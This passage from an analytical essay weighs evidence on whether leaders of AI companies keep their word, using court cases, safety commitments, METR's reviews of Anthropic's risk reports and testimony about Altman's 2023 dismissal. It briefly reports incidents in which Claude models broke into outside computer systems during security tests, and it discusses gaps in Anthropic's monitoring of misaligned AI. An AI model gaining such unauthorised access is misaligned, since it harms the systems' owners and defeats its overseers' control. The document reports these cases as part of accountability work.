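Tesla investors then sued Musk over the same tweets. Before the trial, Judge Edward Chen ruled that the tweets were untrue and that Musk had been reckless about whether they were true, which is worse than an honest error but less serious than a deliberate lie. The jury still had to consider such matters as whether the false statements had been important to investors and had cost them money. In February 2023 the federal jury in San Francisco found Musk not liable, but its verdict did not overturn the judge's finding.

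Musk lost the next big case, which concerned his purchase of Twitter. In May 2022, after agreeing to buy the company for $44 billion, he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until Twitter showed that fake accounts had not overrun its platform. Investors who had sold their shares accused him of using the issue to escape the deal or get a lower price. On March 20, 2026, a jury found that he had defrauded them. Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer upheld most of the verdict in July. Breyer found "substantial evidence of falsity" in the "on hold" tweet but cleared Musk over a second tweet because the market had not reacted to it.

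The verdict is much stronger evidence than the 2018 settlement. The jurors heard both sides, deliberated for nearly four days and rejected some of the investors' claims. But a civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than false, and the case is not over. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026), Musk appealed in November. He argues that nothing tied the fall in Twitter's share price to any falsehood in his tweet, and that the judge should not have let the investors sue as a group. If he wins on either ground, he could escape damages of perhaps $2.6 billion, but the court would not necessarily have found the tweet honest.

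A separate SEC lawsuit accused Musk of missing a 2022 deadline for disclosing his growing stake in Twitter. Bramwell (2026), in *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite ‘Significant Misgivings’*, reports that a judge let him settle for $1.5 million despite serious doubts about the deal. The sum is 1% of the $150 million in investor losses that the SEC alleged, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*. The alleged delay adds little evidence of dishonesty, since people also miss deadlines through carelessness.

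A judge and a jury have each found that Musk told investors something untrue about a takeover, in tweets nearly four years apart. Egan and colleagues found that advisers who offend again tend to repeat the same type of offence. If the same is true of Musk, the court findings are a good reason to distrust what he posts about deals. They are a weaker but still relevant reason to think he would hide a failed safety test from a regulator. He also posts far more than most executives, so he has more chances to say something false and investors have more to sue over.

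Other leaders should face the same standard, and the absence of lawsuits should not count in their favor when nobody could have sued. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026 and OpenAI has yet to list, so neither company's leaders have had much chance to mislead investors in a public market. Cases against a company also need careful reading, because they may not establish what its leader did. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data, without admitting the allegations. The SEC charged the company rather than Zuckerberg.

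### From ordinary stakes to extreme ones

Any prediction of how the head of a leading AI company will act when the stakes are highest has to extrapolate from much smaller temptations, because nobody has a sample of people who have faced such a choice. A financial adviser who cheats a client typically costs his firm a settlement of about $40,000. The head of a leading AI company may have to decide whether to reveal something that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or give a rival control of a technology that governments depend on.

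Past misconduct provides some basis for predicting later misconduct. If people with speeding tickets are also more likely to commit accounting fraud, then misconduct carries over between settings that have little in common, and it would be surprising if AI laboratories were an exception. But outsiders can learn more from bad conduct at low stakes than from good conduct at low stakes. Someone who lied to win a $50,000 contract would presumably lie for a larger prize too. Someone who dealt honestly over the same contract has shown only that $50,000 was not enough to make him lie. He might refuse any sum, or he might lie for $10 million.

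People don't always behave the same way in small matters and large ones. Some tell small lies casually but are scrupulous about anything serious, and large decisions usually attract more scrutiny, which can keep a weak person honest. Still, a leader's years of fair dealing with suppliers and staff can't show what he would do for a far larger prize.

Rare, extreme cases may also cause most of the harm. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest 20% of detected misstatements that inflated income made up 92% of the total amount misstated. A test that predicted ordinary misconduct well could still miss the few most harmful cases.

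Power may change people as well as tempt them. In experiments that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose more often enriched themselves in ways that left the group as a whole worse off. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The experiments involved only small sums and brief periods of power.

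Something similar may happen in companies, partly because supervision weakens. A leader's conduct can get worse even if his character doesn't, if fewer people around him are willing to object. Davidson and colleagues found that the risk of fraud rose by about 6% with each year that a luxury-owning chief executive stayed in the job, and fell by about 6% a year under a frugal one. Over the same years, the luxury owners' boards came to include more of their social contacts. In the year before the fraud began, 61% of chief executives at the fraud companies had social ties to their outside directors, compared with 39% at the matched companies.

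People also don't gain this much power by chance. In sworn pretrial testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of the company, discussed who would control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he expected that person, with very few exceptions, to be "very good with the way of power". He compared the choice to one between politicians, and thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for "a saint" to gain that control.

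Sutskever spoke under oath, but that doesn't make a forecast more reliable. He knew Altman well but was hardly neutral, since he had helped to remove him in 2023, had seen him return within days and had since founded a competitor. A leader can be skilled at gaining power without being dishonest, because reliably keeping his word can win him allies. But if deception helps people win control, the winners will be less honest on average than the contenders as a whole. For example, if 20% of contenders are dishonest and each is twice as likely to win as an honest one, the chance that the winner is dishonest is 33%. An outsider should start from that figure, rather than 20%, before looking at any evidence about the winner.

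## Public commitments and statements compared with what companies did

Most heads of AI companies have no informative court record, but nearly all of their companies have made public promises about safety. Anyone can compare those promises with what the company later did, without needing a subpoena or having to judge the leader's manner. People often make this comparison badly because they remember a promise as broader than it was, or assume that a change they had not heard about was kept secret.

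### How to check a promise

To judge whether a company kept a commitment, an outsider first needs its exact wording and date. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Eight more companies signed in September, and by then the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company that lagged behind its rivals could release its best model without the commitments applying. Anyone who judged a July signatory by the September text might therefore wrongly accuse it of breaking a commitment.

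It also matters who made the promise. If a research team announced it in a blog post that the chief executive barely read, breaking it is weak evidence about his honesty. It is much stronger evidence if he made the promise himself in a statement to a legislature.

The checker should then decide what would count as keeping the promise, preferably before looking at what the company did. Otherwise a supporter and a critic will each pick the standard that gives the answer they want. The standard is easy to set for a promise to publish a document by a certain date, but a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague for anyone to break.

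Outsiders can then compare the commitment with what the company did. If the two differ, they can judge the company's integrity by whether it announced the change beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of dishonest leaders and 30% of honest ones fail to carry out a given safety promise, since everyone's plans change. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so a failure raises the probability that a leader is dishonest from 20% to 29%. Now suppose that 30% of dishonest leaders but only 5% of honest ones would drop the promise without telling anyone. The ratio is then 6, so a silent failure raises the probability from 20% to 60%.

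Anyone checking a company's promises also needs to choose which ones to track before knowing whether they were kept, because a list of broken promises doesn't show how many the company kept.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories in the same way, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported the results of its safety tests. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

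The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta and Amazon each scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Musk's xAI had not signed, so it has no score.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

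These scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, which can differ greatly from what they had done. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found evidence in the company's own published material, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because a description could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero barely develop their own models, so they had little to guard.

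A point also doesn't prove that a company kept its commitment. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

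The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose technical reports are partly meant to help members comply with such commitments. These companies may keep their word better than the other ten, or they may just have more staff writing compliance documents, so the scores are a poor guide to which chief executive can be trusted. The scores are more useful for finding questions, because an interviewer can ask a company about every indicator on which it scored zero. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring future signatories to report what they have done about each commitment, perhaps six months after signing.

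### OpenAI's computing pledge and Altman's answer about equity

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work.

That pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips, even if OpenAI had kept its word. The announcement also left unclear how quickly the team would receive the promised computing power.

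Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it closed the team because it was integrating the work across its research groups. Altman publicly replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Altman said how much computing power the team had received.

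OpenAI did not say what would happen to the pledge when it closed the team that was meant to use the computing power. The commitment therefore appears to have lapsed, though OpenAI could argue that it still had three years to deliver. It is harder to say whether anyone was dishonest, because the pledge may have been sincere in July 2023, before growing demand for ChatGPT took the chips. OpenAI's records of how it allocated them could show when its managers realised that the team would not get its share. If they knew months before Leike complained, they should have told staff who had joined because of the pledge.

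At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman, who was under oath, whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." He owned no shares directly, but he had an indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to head. At the 2026 trial, Musk's side challenged Altman's answer over his indirect interests. OpenAI had explained on its website in 2023 that Altman held no equity directly and that the fund had made a small investment before he worked at OpenAI full-time.

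Altman's answer was true in ordinary speech, because people who have money in a fund do not usually say they own the companies it invests in. But Kennedy wanted to know what Altman stood to gain from OpenAI, and a complete answer would have mentioned the fund. Many honest witnesses would have given the same short reply, and OpenAI's disclosure in the same year makes a plan to hide the interest less likely, so the likelihood ratio is only a little above 1. The senators could have learned much more by asking Altman to list in writing every direct or indirect interest he had in OpenAI and the companies it did business with.

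### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards those models required. Anthropic's board could amend the policy.

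Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard that the model was about to need, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded this in the policy's published list of changes, but the timing looks bad, because a standard is worth less if a company relaxes it just before having to meet it.

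Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping training while rivals carried on would not have helped anyone.

Anthropic withdrew the commitment openly and explained why, which is compatible with integrity. The explanation is less convincing, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause alone matters only when others might not pause, so the promise already covered the case of rivals carrying on. Anthropic's leaders may not have thought this through, or may have expected others to follow their example soon. Amodei has long described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one responsible company raises the standard for the whole industry. The change of policy is consistent with him having believed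 in 2023 that this would work, in which case the promise was sincere but rested on a bad forecast. It is also consistent with him and his colleagues having known that they would not stop while others kept going, in which case the promise misled everyone who relied on it.

Amodei defended the change in October 2026, in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's nine criticisms of the company and summarises Amodei's reply. Amodei said the policy needed flexibility, and he dismissed four of the criticisms, including complaints about huge purchases of computing power, as objections to ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.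 According to the letter, the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from that statement.

Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. It supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of a model called Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. Sacrifices are better evidence than statements, because a leader who only wanted to look responsible would be less willing to make them. Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. They are also evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety, but not necessarily that they keep their word, since a leader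 who cares intensely about safety may be more tempted than others to be less than truthful to advance it.

### Late documents at Google and xAI

In 2023 Google made commitments to the White House, including a promise to publish reports on all significant new public releases that the commitments covered. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short model card on April 16, about three weeks after the release.

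Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published the card before general availability, which came in June. Sixty British parliamentarians still accused Google in August of breaking similar promises that companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

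The disagreement is mostly about wording. The White House text gave no deadline for the reports, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking the promise. But most people would call a model that anyone can use a public release, and a report that arrives three weeks later cannot help people decide whether to use the model in the meantime. The promise has little force if a company can postpone its obligations by labelling a release "experimental". Google's delay is a good reason to read its commitments narrowly in future, but it is weak evidence that Hassabis or anyone else at the company lied.

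xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris. It published a draft that month, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. In May, TechCrunch reported that the company had missed this deadline without acknowledging it on its official channels. xAI published the final framework in August.

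xAI had chosen this deadline itself, yet it missed it by about three months and gave no explanation at the time. By the method used here, that is a clearer broken promise than Google's. The harm was probably small, and a disorganised company could easily have let the date slip without any intention to deceive. There is also no public sign of whether Musk knew about the deadline. What the episode does undermine is confidence in xAI's dated promises, whatever the reason for the delay.

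### The argument over whether Anthropic is untrustworthy

In November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published a long case that the company was untrustworthy, much of it about promises. Samin wrote that Amodei had given two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and would release a model only after a competitor had released an equally capable one. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier.

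Comparing promises with conduct doesn't work here, because no one has produced Amodei's exact words. Some Anthropic employees later said that holding back had been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. Amodei may have spoken carelessly, or his listeners may have heard more than he said. He may also have made a real commitment and changed his mind, chosen words that would reassure investors without binding him, or lied. Several people came away with the same impression, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but they did not all record it independently. One person described a 2022 conversation with Amodei only after Moskovitz's account had become public, which may have changed how they remembered it.

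Samin also criticized Anthropic's exit contracts and its lobbying against parts of AI safety bills that it publicly appeared to welcome. He accused the company of weakening its safety framework without saying so plainly. For instance, it had dropped a commitment to define the next level of danger before training models at the current one. He also pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had said it would act as if AI might prove extremely hard to control until it had good evidence otherwise, but by July 2025 Amodei was saying he saw "absolutely no evidence" that control would be impossible.

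Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that it was useful to have the evidence in one place. But he thought Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic more than to find out what was going on there. Ngo said that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that Samin had not tried to work out how much of the gap between Anthropic's words and actions came from this rather than from deceit. He also objected that "untrustworthy" meant little without a standard of comparison, which could be other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. He thought outsiders underestimate how much these companies' leaders have to handle at once, and how easily even a broadly trustworthy leader will neglect something. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, which gave him no financial reason to defend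 a rival.

Samin replied that a conclusion can be true without being nuanced, and that an organisation with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole. He asked Ngo to name unfair passages and offered to correct them. Ngo answered that the problem ran through the entire piece, though he later gave examples. One was the claim that Anthropic was as focused on commercial success as OpenAI. Readers could not tell whether this claim rested on knowledge of how each company divided its staff and computing power, or only on the fact that both sell products.

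Samin had also said he wanted Anthropic's employees to look at all the facts together and ask in what kind of world they would be most likely. That is the right question, because answering it means estimating a likelihood ratio. But Samin's list contained mainly facts that counted against the company. A critic could compile a damning list about any large organisation that makes many statements over several years, so a reader would also need to know which promises Anthropic kept and what a similar search would find at its competitors.

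Another participant thought that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, only whether it would keep its commitments when it had reasons not to. This is correct for someone who has to rely on a promise. An employee who joined because Anthropic had promised to pause is equally badly off whether the company lied or changed its mind. But Ngo's distinction matters a great deal to someone judging Amodei's integrity.

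Samin had asked Anthropic's staff whether the company's leaders would keep their promises if doing so meant falling behind in the race, and whether they would draw attention to the promises they dropped. Soon afterwards, in February 2026, the leaders gave up the pause commitment because of competition, as Samin had feared, but they did so publicly and explained why.

The other cases supply part of the comparison that Ngo wanted. Anthropic gave clearer notice of its February change than OpenAI gave about its computing pledge or xAI gave about its deadline. But a few well-known cases are not enough to rank the companies. Anthropic also made more detailed promises than most of its competitors, so there were more ways it could break them.

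### Checking claims with private access

Outsiders can see whether a company published a document on time, but not whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI system. They depend on the company, or someone it gives access to, for evidence about the monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic gave private material to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and METR published several reviews of Anthropic's safety claims.

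The most revealing example concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Much of it covers misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence, and thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

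Anthropic published a redacted version of its Risk Report, while METR's reviewers read the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

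So a careful reader of the public report could have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. Anthropic may not have intended to mislead anyone. It admitted in the public version that monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and could be disabled in simple ways. It also said it was withholding the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the data used to train future models. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, and a company set on hiding the problem would have been less likely to show METR the internal report. But a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing weaknesses, and only someone who has seen the withheld material can tell whether it is doing so.

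Everyone else then has to rely on the reviewer, so the terms of the review matter. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto this one. If half of such reviews are unfavourable and a company blocks half of those, two-thirds of the published reviews will be favourable. A favourable review published under a veto is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but an unfavourable one is not, since the company could have blocked it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during its checks, although they made small changes in response to its comments.

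METR got much more access for two documents it published in November, but its readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. But METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell that they were taking much of the assessment on trust.

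Private access also allowed METR to dispute whether a model had reached one of Anthropic's own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Safety frameworks often require a company to act once a model reaches some level, and the company usually decides for itself when that has happened. An outsider with only public information could hardly have challenged Anthropic's decision. In assessing how far AI was speeding up research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. The disagreement therefore looks like a difference of judgment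 and does little to suggest bad faith.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports were mixed, which makes it harder to dismiss METR as biased for or against the company. In March, after reading an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in another report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The first finding, which favours Anthropic, bears more directly on honesty than the second, which mainly criticises the company's reasoning.

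Anthropic also had one of its models check the August report. The Next Web reports that the company gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with an acknowledgement of the conflict of interest. Such a check might catch mistakes, but it gives outsiders little independent reason to believe the report, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and decided what it could read.

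Preparing for an outside reviewer can uncover errors. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of the models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a batch that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Its July count seems to have been an honest error, but the public figure might have stayed at three without METR's request.

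## Testimony from former colleagues

Former colleagues can report what a chief executive told them in private, and sometimes what he told someone else about the same matter. No outside reviewer sits in on these conversations, though some can read internal documents, as METR's reviewers could with Anthropic's internal report.

OpenAI is the best documented case, because several of Sam Altman's former colleagues testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether Altman is honest, but Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on his honesty. That more people have testified about Altman doesn't necessarily mean he is less honest than his rivals. Amodei and Hassabis haven't faced a similar trial, so outsiders don't know what their former colleagues would say under oath.

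### Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023

On November 16, 2023, four members of OpenAI's board signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. They told Altman on a video call the next day. Their public announcement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

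The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had left the board.

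Those 750 signatures are very weak evidence of Altman's honesty. The signatories complained that the way the board had dismissed him had put the company's work at risk. Few of them can have known what he had told the directors. Many presumably also had money at stake, since an employee's share of OpenAI would be worth little if everyone left for Microsoft.

Sutskever's change of side is also weaker evidence for Altman than it seems. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Sutskever testified he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction. He regretted his part in the dismissal, but he could have regretted it because it threatened the company, while still believing that Altman lied.

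### Where Sutskever's memo came from

Sutskever had set out his accusations in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support his claims, and he thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Altman therefore had no chance to correct the memo before the directors read it.

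Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew what was in it. According to one passage, Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also repeated something Murati told him about why Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had left an earlier job. He told Eddy that it hadn't occurred to him to ask Brockman.

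Firsthand testimony reports what the witness saw or heard, and secondhand testimony reports what someone else told the witness. The Y Combinator claim had been told at least three times, by Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever, by the time the directors read it. If each person passes on a story accurately 90% of the time (an invented figure), the story would still be accurate after three tellings about 73% of the time, assuming Lightcap had it right. Sutskever told Eddy he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". His memo had suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether they had.

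Some of Sutskever's memo did rest on his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded this as lying. But Sutskever presumably heard only one of those conversations. Any accusation that a leader tells different people different things has this problem, because each listener knows only half of it firsthand. To prove it, someone would need two witnesses who each remember the leader's words, or messages that record them. Even then, the leader may have changed his mind between the two conversations.

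Sutskever had also reached his conclusion long before he wrote the memo. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He spent about a year collecting evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), or months, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Either way, the memo has the same weakness as Samin's list of complaints about Anthropic, because readers cannot tell what the same effort would have turned up about an honest chief executive.

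### The claim that lawyers had cleared a model

The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model had to go through the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. This allegation deserves a close look because it is specific, it concerns a safety check, and Murati repeated it under oath.

On May 6, 2026, the jury saw a recording of Mira Murati's deposition. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati testified Altman had told her the legal department had decided a model did not need to go to the safety board. She said she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. When a lawyer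 asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she answered no.

Murati knows firsthand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she can't know from those exchanges alone what Kwon had told Altman. If Kwon had told him plainly that the model needed a review, Altman lied to her. But Kwon might have said something narrower, such as that no law required a review, and Altman might have carelessly taken that as clearance. Kwon might also have answered Altman hastily and then been more careful when Murati, the chief technology officer, asked. Her "no" is firsthand evidence that the two men's accounts conflicted, but it is an inference about why.

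Sutskever adds nothing to this, although his memo made the accusation first. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and he never spoke to Kwon. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, since Eddy called the episode "the Turbo matter". Eddy asked whether the model had gone through the safety board, and Sutskever said he didn't know. He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but later realised he hadn't known.

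According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the safety board, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. If both women were talking about the same model, this appears to conflict with Murati's statement that she made sure the review took place. The review may have come after the release, or Toner may have been relying on something she had heard. Dated records from the safety board would show whether and when it reviewed the model.

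Toner partly supports Murati on another point, since both say Altman told them the model was exempt. That makes it less likely that Murati misheard him, but it doesn't show that he was lying, because he would have told them both the same thing if he had wrongly believed it.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also put the allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about how nonprofits should behave. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the facts Molo gave him (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His answer helps outsiders judge how serious the conduct would be if it happened, but he did not know whether it had.

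Kwon's account matters most here, but Murati's testimony gives only her version of it. A regulator or journalist could ask Kwon in writing what he told Altman about this model and the safety board, when, and in what words. Until he answers, outsiders have good reason to believe that Altman gave Murati wrong information about a safety check, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it was wrong.

### General impressions and specific events

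Altman's own testimony was mostly general. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first said he believed himself honest and trustworthy. Molo pointed out that this wasn't the question, and Altman said, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Nobody can check these answers, and they don't address what he told Murati about the lawyers.

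His accusers were often just as general. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." That is firsthand evidence of their doubts, but it doesn't show whether they were right. She also relayed reports the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. By the time Molo cross-examined Altman, Hairsine reports, this had become testimony that Altman fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

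Specific accusations are more useful because someone can check them. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, said the whole board had been extremely concerned that such a release could happen without anyone telling them. Both directors knew firsthand that they had received no notice, and board minutes and emails could confirm this.

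It is less clear why nobody told them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and its managers may not have expected it to attract much attention. An honest but careless chief executive might not have thought the launch worth mentioning to the board. Toner drew a harsher conclusion. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she said the board was used to not being well informed, and that this led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role."

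Zilis was also uneasy about a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, and she thought the deal came "out of left field". But Altman and Brockman had apparently disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote on the deal, which would count slightly in favour of their honesty even if the deal was a poor one. Musk's lawyers also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe and the chip company Cerebras, in which Axios says Altman has a financial stake. Such stakes create conflicts of interest, but holding them is dishonest only if he hides them from people entitled to know.

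Other testimony was about the company's priorities. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products and had disbanded her team. She said the company would struggle to achieve its mission without the team's work. She may be right, but a leader can openly put products first without deceiving anyone.

In a 2024 podcast, Toner had already described how Altman dealt with the board's concerns. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, such as that something "wasn't a big deal" or that someone had misinterpreted it. Any one of these explanations could have been correct, but the more separate incidents there were, the less likely it is that all the explanations were. Later incidents are weaker evidence than the first few, however, because once directors distrust a chief executive, they start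 to see deception in things they would previously have let pass.

### Records made at the time

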